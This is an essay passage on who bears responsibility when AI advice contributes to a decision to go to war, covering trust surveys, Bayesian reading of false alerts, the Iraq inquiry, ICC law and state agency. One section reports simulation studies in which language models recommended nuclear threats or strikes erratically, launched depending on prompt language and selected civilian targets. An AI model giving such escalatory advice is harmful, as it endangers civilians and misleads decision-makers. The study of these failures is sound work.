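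Lushenko concludes that officers do not accept AI uncritically. That fits the evidence on cadets, but he measured what officers said, and stated trust can predict behaviour poorly. In the West Point comparison, cadets and the public scored almost the same on trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, even though the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often.

His descriptions also included outcomes. An officer who says she distrusts a system after reading that it was involved in hundreds of civilian deaths is judging a known result, whereas leaders have to decide whether to rely on advice before they know how it will turn out.

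Lushenko presents his findings as evidence about strategic decisions, but he asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army was already using the technology. *Trust but Verify*, a shorter Modern War Institute account of what appears to be the same survey, describes it as a study of willingness to work with AI "on the battlefield". Lushenko argues that officers probably use similar considerations at every level of war, but he did not ask them whether a war should begin. The survey therefore does not show how officers would judge an AI system's warning of an imminent attack.

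Some of the results also concern responsibility. Officers who wanted Congress to approve military uses of AI tended to trust it more, by about 0.14, though this result was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Lushenko suggests that approval from political authorities may help to shield commanders from blame. One officer wrote of wanting a strike system to be more than 95 per cent accurate if no human could be held accountable for it. That officer wanted accuracy to make up for missing accountability, which is different from believing that the machine was accountable.

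### How responsible people feel

The most direct test of felt responsibility used a civilian task. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people recruited online watched ten videos from a delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants an AI system had greyed out unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one selectable. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

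People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. The effect was large. By a standard conversion of the test result, the number of actions explains about 36 per cent of the variation in people's ranked answers about themselves. People with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation. But people with two actions felt as responsible as people with six. So AI can narrow someone's options considerably without making her feel less responsible, as long as she still has a choice.

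The groups that felt less responsible themselves rated the developer's responsibility about the same as the other groups did. The evidence on the AI is less clear. Faas and colleagues summarise judgments of the AI's responsibility as unchanged, but their detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. The difference was small, explaining about 4 per cent of the variation by the same conversion. All groups assigned the AI some responsibility, as Erskine would expect of people who treat a machine as a moral agent.

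The main result supports her less than it first appears to. People with one available action had less control than the others, so they may have been right to feel less responsible for the flights as a whole. They could reject the action, but doing nothing would not have saved the drone, and they rejected it in only 22 of 700 decisions. A cabinet that receives a single recommendation to strike is in a different position, because refusing would often be the best choice. But if officials present the recommendation as the only realistic option, ministers might feel less responsible, as these participants did, even though they remain free to refuse.

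Nobody could have prevented the crash on the last flight, whether they had one action or six. If participants had that crash in mind when they gave their ratings, those with several actions felt more responsible even though they had no more power to avoid it. That would suggest that a sense of responsibility can depend on the appearance of choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by giving overseers choices that make no difference.

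Their results also imply a trade-off for governments. People with only one available action made the fewest mistakes, because the AI had removed the bad options. A government that wants an overseer who can be responsible has to accept some of the errors that come with a real choice. If it won't accept them, it has to justify having an overseer at all.

Another weakness of questionnaires is that people may give answers that make them look good. Some psychologists therefore measure the sense of agency, the feeling that one is performing an act and causing its effects. Participants press a key, something happens, and they estimate the time between the two. They tend to give a shorter estimate when they chose to press the key than when something moved their finger for them, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

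Oimann and Salatino (2025), researchers at the Belgian Royal Military Academy, review experiments of this kind in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*. They report that making moral decisions strengthens the sense of agency, and that working with an autonomous system does not seem to weaken people's conscious engagement in morally difficult tasks. These findings count against a simple version of the moral buffer. But people can feel that they performed an act without accepting blame for it. For example, a soldier can know that he pulled the trigger and still think that the officer who gave the order is responsible.

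In experiments by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, both the participants who gave orders and those who carried them out had a weaker sense of agency, as Oimann and Salatino explain. Responsibility did not simply pass from the person who obeyed to the person who commanded. Yet people who gave orders rated themselves more responsible when the subordinate was a robot than when it was a human.

This seems to clash with the drone study, where AI reduced felt responsibility in one group. The results may differ because Caspar's commanders told a robot what to do, whereas the drone overseers chose from the options an AI system allowed. Ministers who receive a single recommendation are more like the overseers, while leaders who authorise automated self-defence are more like the commanders and might feel more responsible than if they had delegated to people.

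Caspar's findings on human hierarchies also affect how to design a fair test. Ministers already receive advice that has passed through many people, which may weaken their sense of agency before any AI is involved. An experiment should therefore compare AI advice with human advice, because comparing it with no advice would attribute to AI effects that any adviser might have.

Soldiers may also differ from civilians in their sense of agency. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study that did not involve AI, found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when disobeying orders, even when disobeying helped someone. It is unknown whether officers would experience overriding an AI recommendation in the same way, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings from online volunteers apply to armed forces, or that findings from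 cadets apply to elected ministers.

### How onlookers assign blame

A leader who hopes to shift the blame to AI needs the public to agree. Kneer and Christen tested public attitudes with a version of Sparrow's example, in which an aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Some participants from the United States, Germany and Japan judged a case in which a commander sent a human pilot, while others judged a case in which the commander sent an autonomous system.

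According to Oimann and Salatino's account of the study, participants in all three countries were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible. But Japanese participants held commanders equally responsible whether or not they had sent a machine, and German and American participants held them significantly more responsible when they had. Leaders who try to shift blame to a machine might therefore fail, at least in Germany and the United States.

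The result also suggests that people do not treat blame as a fixed amount, since participants blamed the machine without blaming the commander less. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that calling machines responsible will excuse the people who use them, although the evidence comes from a single imaginary war crime, not a decision to go to war.

The participants did seem to leave a gap in one respect, because they held the commander who sent a machine less responsible than a human pilot who committed the same crime. Oimann and Salatino take this to mean that people do not transfer all of the pilot's responsibility to the commander when a machine replaces the pilot. A simpler explanation is that participants thought the pilot's act was worse, since he deliberately bombs people who have surrendered, while the commander sends an aircraft that does so. Participants who thought this would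 give the same ratings without believing that any blame was missing.

Such studies can help predict how voters and juries will react, but they cannot settle who deserves blame, since public anger at a commander does not show that she was careless. Lushenko cites *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) among studies showing that people tend to blame the machine when a human and a machine make a mistake together. The paper reports three survey experiments on the American public that varied how autonomous a system was and measured trust in it separately from blame for the drone operator. Separate measures are useful because people might trust a system more and still blame an operator for relying on it.

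### From individuals to cabinets

These experiments do not test Erskine's claim about institutions, which is the hardest part of her prediction to test, because participants answered alone or in pairs. A cabinet might resist a false alarm better than its members would individually, since one sceptical minister could ask for the error rate. It might also do worse if every minister assumed that someone else had already asked.

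An institution can defer to a machine even if none of its members shows automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the intelligence agency in the false-warning case has a rule that analysts must pass every alert to the cabinet as a confirmed threat. Each analyst could doubt the alert, and say so in a survey, but still follow the rule, so the agency would defer to the system completely. The fault would lie with the officials who wrote the rule.

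Kahn and colleagues propose studying this with laboratory experiments on teams. For the resort to force, researchers could form groups of three, give each the same alert that a neighbour is about to attack, and tell half the groups that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from human analysts. Every group could get the error rates, but only by asking. The researchers could record how many groups asked, how many voted to strike, and how responsible each member felt after learning that the alert was false. If the groups with AI advice asked less often and felt less responsible, despite having the same power to refuse, that would be much better evidence for Erskine's prediction than any of these studies. Former ministers and senior officials would make better participants than students, though they too would know that no lives were at stake.

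## Political leaders and their officials

A minister has duties before she agrees to a war, even if she feels that a machine has taken the decision out of her hands. Most of them are duties to find things out. No leader can watch a border herself, so she has to rely on others, and relying on AI is no worse in principle than relying on an intelligence chief. In either case, she owes it to the people who may die to find out how far she should believe the advice.

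### What a leader should ask

In the false-warning case, the prime minister should first ask how the agency reached its conclusion. If software raised the alert and analysts only passed it on, she has a single source, however many officials signed the briefing. She needs to know how often the system is wrong, who measured this, and whether they did so in conditions like the present ones. She should also ask what information the system lacks. A model that counts tanks in satellite images has no data on whether the neighbour is reacting to her own army's exercises. Finally, she should ask who disagrees, because officials often cut doubts when they shorten a report for their superiors.

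She can do all of this without understanding the software. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that nobody can fully understand from systems that particular users cannot understand because they lack the training or the time. They regard most large learning systems as opaque in both ways. They add that using one may be negligent if its unpredictability is likely to cause dangers that users can foresee. A leader therefore has more to ask about when a system is opaque. If nobody can explain an alert, she has to judge it by the system's past performance and other evidence.

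In one example, security software wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. A human reviewer prevents a tragedy because he can check the video himself and see that the man has no weapon. A cabinet cannot see a neighbouring country's intentions in the same way, so someone has to arrange a source of evidence that does not depend on the AI system.

A leader with ten minutes to decide has no time to test the AI system or settle who may challenge its alerts. She has to do both in peacetime. She can delegate these tasks, but she then has to check that somebody carried them out.

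### How much an alert should change her mind

With a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an alert is 18 times as likely when the neighbour is preparing an attack as when it is not (0.9 ÷ 0.05), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. If the neighbour prepares an attack in 1 per cent of periods, an alert raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, the 15 per cent chance found earlier.

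The alert is strong evidence, since it raises the chance of an attack about fifteenfold. An attack is still unlikely because the chance was so low before the alert.

That starting point, which statisticians call the prior, affects the answer more than anything a supplier can advertise. The false-alarm rate may also change. Officials measured the 5 per cent rate over quiet periods in general, but in a crisis a frightened neighbour may move troops to defend itself, and these movements can look like preparations for an attack. The last column below shows the results if this raises the false-alarm rate to 30 per cent.

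| Chance of preparations before the alert | Chance after the alert, 5% false alarms | Chance after the alert, 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 15% | 3% |
| 5% | 49% | 14% |
| 10% | 67% | 25% |
| 20% | 82% | 43% |
| 33% | 90% | 60% |

A minister who treats the 90 per cent detection rate as the chance of an attack would be right only if the neighbour prepared one in one of every three periods. If she asks how often such attacks happen, she can see without any mathematics that this is absurd for a country that has not attacked anyone in decades.

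Reasonable ministers could disagree about the prior. If one starts at 1 per cent and another at 10, the alert raises their estimates to 15 and 67 per cent, and they ought to argue about why their priors differ. A cabinet is at fault if it never considered what the prior should be, or if it raised its estimate because of troop movements that the system had already counted, but not merely because its figure later looks wrong.

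A second alert may add little. If its errors were independent of the first alert's, it would raise the chance from 15 per cent to about 77 per cent. But if the same misread satellite image caused both alerts, the chance would stay at 15 per cent.

### Degrees of fault

If the ministers asked all these questions, obtained independent evidence and were still deceived by a forgery that no competent analyst could have detected, their mistake about the facts is excusable. Ministers who never thought to ask for the error rates are negligent, because a careful person in their position would have asked. Ministers who knew that most alerts were false and ordered a strike anyway without investigating further are reckless, meaning that they consciously took an unjustified risk.

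Wilful ignorance is harder to classify. A prime minister might suspect that the system is unreliable and tell her staff not to bring her the test results, so that she can later say she did not know. She lacks the knowledge that a reckless leader has, but only because she avoided it. She seems at least as blameworthy, since she put her own position ahead of learning the truth about whether people should die.

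Negligence is the most disputed of these faults. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that ignorance is culpable only if it traces back to something the person did while knowing it was wrong. On their view, a minister who never thought to ask about false alarms would be blameless unless her failure to ask resulted from an earlier wrong she knowingly committed. Such wrongs are hard to find, and Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

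This would excuse too many people, including a surgeon who forgets to count the swabs. Someone who accepts a demanding job also accepts its standards of care. If she can meet those standards and other people's lives depend on her doing so, forgetting is a failure to take those lives seriously enough.

Ministers may be to blame for a failure that occurred long before the crisis. Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyesight by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger because he did not read his medical journal. Smith calls this earlier lapse a "benighting act" because it causes his later ignorance. Similarly, ministers may do everything they can in the ten minutes after an alert and still be to blame because, three years earlier, they adopted the system untested or closed the office that checked its warnings.

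Smith asks whether a doctor who injures a patient because he neglected to read a medical journal is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting to read. Another doctor might neglect the same journal and never meet a patient it would have helped. Similarly, two governments could be equally careless in buying the same untested system, but if only one is unlucky enough to start a war because of it, only that government has deaths to answer for.

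Responsibility can be traced back to ministers' decision to adopt the system only if they could have foreseen this kind of disaster at the time. A prime minister who inherited the system last week did not choose it, but if her government is still using it after she has been in office for a year, she has chosen to keep it.

Some writers, including Simpson in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, would place most of the responsibility on the people and institutions that approve an AI system before it is used. Simpson's example is a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it helped win the game. A commander who receives an equally strange recommendation can judge it only by the system's overall reliability,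 and establishing that is mainly someone else's job. Simpson argues that if she follows the guidance for using the system, she is absolved of blame for the result.

Simpson's argument concerns command during a war, and it is of little help to a head of government deciding whether to go to war. She leads the institutions that approve such systems, so responsibility that moves up the hierarchy returns to her. A later version of AlphaGo learned by playing itself 4.9 million times, but no system will ever have a comparable record in predicting wars. Simpson also says that commanders may not sacrifice success to make a decision explainable. But a political leader chooses the objectives that commanders are given, and she owes other states and her own citizens a justification for the war.

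### Iraq without AI

Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how leaders can go wrong with flawed intelligence even without AI. The government said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to develop nuclear ones. After the invasion, nobody found such weapons ready for use. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, concluded that the intelligence was flawed and should have been challenged, that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that war had not been a last resort.

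The intelligence failures before the Iraq war correspond to the questions a leader should ask. In September 2002 the Secret Intelligence Service told Prime Minister Tony Blair about a new source on Iraq's production of chemical weapons. The source described glass containers, which are not typical of chemical munitions, and someone pointed out that a Hollywood film had shown nerve agent stored in glass. By February 2003 the service had concluded that the source was lying, but it did not tell the prime minister's office. Blair had also signed a foreword to a public dossier, in which he said the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry thought that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, should have told him that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt.

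Its most important finding for AI advice is that neither the committee nor the officials making policy ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any such weapons. They were almost certain from the start that it did, so weak evidence seemed to confirm their belief. In an earlier review, Lord Butler and his colleagues expressed surprise that nobody had formally re-evaluated the intelligence as United Nations inspectors kept finding little.

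Others with the same information might not have made Blair's mistake. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the cabinet the day before the Commons voted on the war and told Parliament that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction "in the commonly understood sense of the term". The inquiry's account makes Blair's belief in the weapons look more negligent than dishonest, and the intelligence services share the fault. His certainty in public is harder to excuse, because he had access to caveats that the public did not see.

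AI could have made the error harder to find. A system trained on analysts' past assessments would have reproduced their belief that the weapons existed, and its output would have looked like independent confirmation. Investigators could question people about a lying informant, but they may be unable to reconstruct why an opaque system raised an alert.

### What simulated crises make foreseeable

What a leader should have known depends partly on what researchers have published. Tests of language models in simulated crises reveal weaknesses that a careful government should expect, though they cannot show how a cabinet would use the models' advice.

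One weakness of AI advice is that a model may answer the same question differently each time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the countries and framing, and posed each version five times. Four of the seven authors work for Scale AI, which sells a language model to US national-security agencies. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. If a model recommends one of these in two runs out of five, a prime minister who sees a single run has a 40 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation, and cannot tell from that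 run that the model usually recommends neither.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of escalation responses, but making nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. They chose a threat or strike much more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues point out that this gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias. They had no human answers for comparison, and the multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

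Small changes to the instructions can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one scenario the country was already winning, so a strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when the English prompt also told it to write out its analysis in English, and in 37 per cent when that prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

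The high launch rates are weak evidence about real crises, because the prompt included an instruction to win, left out civilians and made victory certain if the models launched. But an instruction about the language of the analysis also affected whether the models recommended a massacre, and no minister would expect that of her adviser.

Deadlines may have a similar effect. In the 21 games of Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, pairs of models chose their moves simultaneously. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The simulation also replaced some moves with harsher ones to represent accidents,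 and twice this turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

A government's choice of model is a moral decision, even when it is based on price or speed, because models differ in how often they select civilian targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts in which LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini-2.5 selected 0.90. These results are evidence about the conduct of war, not about the decision to start one.

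These results apply to particular versions of the models, so officials would have to test the system they use. They could repeat each question, change the wording and remove the deadline, then show ministers how much the answers vary. A government that acted on a single answer from an untested model could no longer claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

### Whether advice from AI improves or erodes judgment

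A leader may ask the right questions and still judge badly. Neil Renic, who writes in the just war tradition, thinks AI advice makes this more likely. In Erskine and Miller's summary, he argues that decision-support systems prevent the people who rely on them from developing moral and political wisdom, and weaken what he calls a "tragic sensibility". Leaders need both qualities to ask the right questions about a war.

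Karina Vold is more hopeful. She suggests AI could narrow and rank the possible courses of action, help people picture a complicated situation, and make up for human weaknesses such as exhaustion. A minister on her third night without sleep might well judge better with a clear display of her options than with forty pages of cables.

They disagree most sharply about using software to narrow the options. Vold counts this as a benefit, but good judgment consists largely of choosing which options deserve attention. If the software discards an apology or a quiet offer of talks because it cannot estimate their chances of success, the minister may deliberate carefully without ever considering the best choice. Wood and Rebera make a related point about targeting, where a system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason to spare him. They argue that good judgment about such cases does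 not reduce to rules; otherwise, engineers could build those rules into the machine.

Renic's claim about erosion fits officials better than heads of government. A skill decays when people stop practising it, and most prime ministers have never practised deciding whether to start a war. Staff who assess threats every day have much more skill to lose. After ten years of relying on software, a ministry might stop producing officials who could tell a prime minister that an alert made no sense.

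How a government uses an AI system probably matters more than whether it has one. Before the Iraq war, nobody examined the possibility that the weapons did not exist. A language model could have written the best case for that possibility in a few minutes, and ministers would have had to answer it. The same model could also have written a more polished version of the dossier. Nobody has tested Renic's or Vold's predictions on leaders over the years that a change in character would take.

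### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have promised to keep human judgment in nuclear decisions more than in any other kind. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will remain in control of nuclear use. Erskine and Miller report that the United States has pledged human involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In 2024, 61 states also supported a non-binding document that calls for human control and involvement in such actions.

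The pledges usefully rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they do not specify what the human must be able to do. Erskine and Miller fear that a leader could end up merely endorsing conclusions she can neither understand nor check. They also doubt there would be a single loop. Rival intelligence agencies may each use their own AI, and a president could receive several conflicting assessments, or a single one that hides the conflict.

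Simpson describes a case from the conduct of war in which a human in the loop has almost no responsibility. A future naval gun must engage 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds, and an operator has to hold down a button for it to fire. She approves every shot, but Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for mistakes, because she would lack the time or the knowledge of the situation to decide properly.

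A president who has a few minutes and a single stream of AI-processed warnings is in a better position than this operator, but still not a good enough one. Her signature ensures that somebody must answer for the launch. Her blame for a mistaken launch depends on whether she had time to think, evidence from outside the system and a practical option of waiting. Presidents and their governments largely determine those conditions in advance, through the forces they build and the warning time they accept. A leader who keeps a system that gives her only four minutes to decide is therefore not fully excused by the lack of time.

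In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. That expectation did not come from the system. A pledge of human control ensures more than a human signature only if officials have independent grounds for judging a system's warnings and are willing to contradict them, and if their superiors listen.

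### Analysts, lawyers and dissenters

Officials like Petrov, who did not decide whether the Soviet Union would go to war, have different duties from their leaders. An analyst's duty is to report what the evidence supports and how reliable it is. If the analyst in the false-warning case writes "an attack is imminent" when she knows that most alerts are false, she is to blame for misleading the cabinet, even if its members should have asked how reliable the alert was. The ministers are at fault if she reports a 15 per cent chance of an attack and they strike anyway.

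A legal adviser depends on facts that other people supply. On 7 March 2003 Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, advised Blair that there was a reasonable case for the legality of an invasion, but that a further Security Council resolution would be the safest course. He soon took a firmer view that the war would be lawful. This view depended on Iraq having committed further breaches of its obligations. He asked Blair to confirm that it had, and Blair did, but the Chilcot inquiry could not establish on what basis. The cabinet never saw the advice of 7 March, and the inquiry found that ministers should have been told of the legal uncertainties.

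So the prime minister treated the lawyer's advice as permission, although that advice relied on the prime minister's own account of the facts. The same could easily happen with an AI alert. If the lawyer advises that a strike is lawful "provided that an attack is imminent", and the cabinet takes this as approval, nobody has decided whether an attack is imminent. A careful adviser would say how much evidence the law requires and ask who has checked that evidence.

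Dissenting officials can break such a circle. Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, told the foreign secretary that invading without a further resolution would be unlawful, but the foreign secretary rejected his advice. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, one of Wood's deputies, resigned. Officials who object clearly and refuse to help are usually not to blame for the war. Those who object but then help carry it out share responsibility for what they contribute, though a reasonable belief that they could limit the damage may reduce their blame.

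Dissent also changes the leader's responsibility. Before anyone objects, she may be merely negligent about a weakness in the alert. Once an official has told her that most alerts are false, she can no longer say that it never occurred to her, and she is reckless if she ignores the official's warning. Officials therefore have reason to put objections in writing, and investigators have reason to be suspicious of leaders whose staff never seem to have raised any.

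### Criminal liability for aggression

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try leaders for starting an unlawful war. Article 8 *bis* of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, defines the crime of aggression as planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression, such as an invasion or a bombardment. The act's character, gravity and scale must also make it a "manifest violation" of the United Nations Charter. The court has had jurisdiction over the crime since July 2018, but unless the Security Council refers a case, it cannot try nationals of states outside the treaty, such as the United States, Russia and China. Member states could also opt out of this jurisdiction.

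Only people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime of aggression, and the same restriction applies to anyone accused of helping them. In the false-warning case, those who meet this test are the prime minister and probably the other two members of the war cabinet. The analyst and the legal adviser normally would not. Because the test is effective control, an unofficial adviser who ran the government in practice could be liable, while a ceremonial president might not be.

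Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the facts that made the use of force inconsistent with the Charter, and the facts that made the violation manifest. They need not prove that she knew the use of force was illegal. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes liability if it left the accused without the required knowledge. The article does not say that the mistake must be reasonable, and it makes no difference whether the mistake came from a machine, a forgery or a scout's error.

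The court's treatment of the false alert would depend on what the law of self-defence allows. If a state may use force only after an attack has begun, the strike would have been unlawful even if the alert had been correct. The ministers knew that no attack had begun, so their mistake would be about the law, and such a mistake is rarely a defence. But because states disagree about anticipatory self-defence, judges might decide that the violation was not manifest.

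If the law instead permits force against an attack that really is imminent, ministers who sincerely believed the alert did not know that no attack was coming. They would probably be acquitted, however careless they had been. Reckless ministers might be acquitted too. ICC judges held in 2009, in a case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that the statute's general standard of intent and knowledge does not include recklessness, and a leader who thinks an alert is probably false may not count as knowing that it is.

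A third possibility is that the law permits a strike when a state reasonably believes that an attack is imminent. The relevant facts would then include how strong the evidence was. Ministers who had learned that the chance of an imminent attack was only 15 per cent would know the facts that made their belief unreasonable, and prosecutors could use this against them. Ministers who had never asked would lack that knowledge, so the law would give leaders a reason to avoid questions they are morally required to ask. Judges could remove that reason by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the statute does not expressly allow this.

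Military commanders face a stricter rule than political leaders. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks explains that a commander can be criminally liable for her troops' violations of the law of armed conflict if she should have known about them and could have stopped them. He questions whether this is fair when an AI weapon behaves in ways she could not reasonably foresee, and considers extending liability to officials who tested the weapon and should have foreseen the problem. No comparable "should have known" standard applies to aggression, so a prime minister who negligently starts a war commits no crime under Article 8 *bis*. Her state may still be liable for a strike made in mistaken self-defence, because its liability does not depend on convicting her.

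## The state as a responsible agent

A prime minister who carelessly starts a war may have committed no crime, and her officials may have good excuses. The people she attacked will still say her country attacked them, and will expect its government to answer for the war long after she has left office. This may only be shorthand for blaming her and her ministers, but some philosophers think a state can literally have duties, and be to blame for breaking them, in addition to the duties and faults of the people in it.

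### How a state can decide and act

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French made an influential case that business corporations act intentionally, for reasons their directors need not share. He based it on a corporation's internal decision structure, which has two parts. One is a chart of offices that determines who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's and not just the wish of the people who took it, for instance because it went through the proper procedure and fits established policy. Directors may, for example, vote for a merger out of vanity or fear for their jobs, while the corporation merges to enter a new market.

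A war cabinet can work the same way. One minister votes for a strike because she is frightened, another because he wants to keep his post, and a third because she always follows the prime minister. The state's reason, which the cabinet secretary records and the ambassador gives to the United Nations, is that an attack was imminent.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gives a better reason to treat groups as agents than French's account, which a sceptic could dismiss as a new way of describing what the directors do. The book starts from the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions produce a contradiction. List and Pettit had proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments on connected questions if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way.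 A group that wants to stay consistent therefore has to relax one of these conditions, for instance by letting its earlier decisions limit its later ones. Its view on a question can then differ from what most of its members think.

Suppose a cabinet resolved last year never to treat troop movements alone as proof of a coming attack. This year, a neighbour's troop movements convince all three ministers that an attack is coming. If they keep to the resolution, the government's position is that the evidence is insufficient, although no minister believes it. Predicting what this state will do requires knowing its rules as well as its ministers' opinions.

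Toni Erskine applies this kind of argument to international politics. She calls an organisation an institutional moral agent if it has:

- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities
- a decision-making structure that can commit it to a policy some or all of its members reject, and that lets it examine its own reasons
- ways of turning its decisions into action
- an identity that lasts over time
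- a conception of itself as a unit

Most states meet all five criteria, unlike a crowd, which meets hardly any. A country whose government has collapsed can no longer decide much or carry out its decisions, even if it keeps its seat at the United Nations.

Erskine also claims that waging war is necessarily a corporate act, meaning an act of the organisation as a whole. The political theorist Michael Walzer similarly calls war "a matter of state policy, not of individual volition". War differs from a riot, which also needs many people, in that people in different roles carry out a decision that binds them whether or not they agree with it. For example, a pilot who voted against the government must still fly. A rogue general who fires a missile across the border may kill hundreds of people, but his country has not decided to go to war unless its government joins the fighting.

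This supports the claim that we need to mention the state to describe a war properly. It doesn't yet show that we can blame the state, since the parts of an engine also work together. To be open to blame, the state must be able to examine its reasons and change its conduct in response, so whether we can blame it depends mostly on the second of Erskine's criteria.

### Whether only people can be to blame

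In 1948 the philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility a barbarous notion. Manuel Velasquez defended the individualist view more carefully in 1983, arguing that an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out with their own body. In his view, a corporation has no mind or body apart from those of its members, so its supposed intentions are figures of speech, and only its members can be to blame.

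Defenders of group agency can answer that it matters whether an agent responds to reasons, not what it is made of. An individualist may accept this and still insist that only the people inside the organisation respond to reasons. The disagreement then centres on cases in which many people each act passably but together produce a result that none of them would defend.

Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry criticised several individuals, including the crewman who was asleep when he should have closed the doors. It also concluded that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Captains had asked for a warning light that showed whether the doors were closed, and managers had dismissed their requests. When prosecutors charged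 the company with manslaughter, the judge ordered an acquittal, because English law then allowed a company to be convicted only if a senior person was individually guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that courts can convict an organisation because of how its senior managers ran it. The new law exempts military operations and decisions on public policy, so it would not apply to a government that started a war.

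The ferry case shows that people looking for one guilty person can overlook a fault in how people worked together, though an individualist could still blame the company's managers one by one.

Another worry is that leaders will use the state's responsibility to escape their own. Defendants at Nuremberg argued that international law applied only to states, but the judges replied that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". In principle, finding a state at fault is no reason to blame its leaders less, and under the Rome Statute, holding individuals responsible does not affect the responsibility of states. In practice, a government may find it convenient to express the nation's regret, pay compensation and treat the matter as closed. That is a reason to investigate ministers as well as the state, even after the state has apologised.

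Punishing a state is harder to defend, because the punishment falls on people. Sanctions can impoverish citizens who marched against the war. Erskine accepts that a state's people matter for their own sake and the state does not, so a punishment that ignores them is unjust. She also discusses the indirect harm people suffer when a weakened organisation can no longer provide services they depend on.

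Blaming a state need not lead to punishing it. Other states can condemn the war, demand an apology and insist that the government change its procedures, without making anyone poorer. Compensation does cost money, but how citizens should share that cost is a separate question from whether their state did wrong.

If voters replace the whole cabinet after the false-warning war, no member of the new government is to blame for the war, but most people would still expect the new government to apologise and make amends. The individualist also has trouble explaining this expectation. It is easy to explain if the state itself did wrong, because the new ministers act for the same state.

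### Whether blaming the state fills a gap or hides one

Suppose the ministers in the false-warning case never asked how often the alerts were wrong. They are then to blame, so there is no gap in responsibility. The state may also be at fault if its procedures let a cabinet go to war without anyone presenting the error rates. But blaming only the state would hide the ministers' negligence.

Now suppose the fault developed slowly. When officials installed the system, analysts spent ten hours checking each alert before passing it on. Every year a new manager saw that the checks had found nothing serious lately and shortened them by a fifth. After ten years analysts were spending just over an hour on each alert (10 × 0.8¹⁰), which is too little to find out whether an intercepted message and the system's alert rest on the same source. Each manager made a small cut that looked sensible at the time,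 and each may have a fair excuse.

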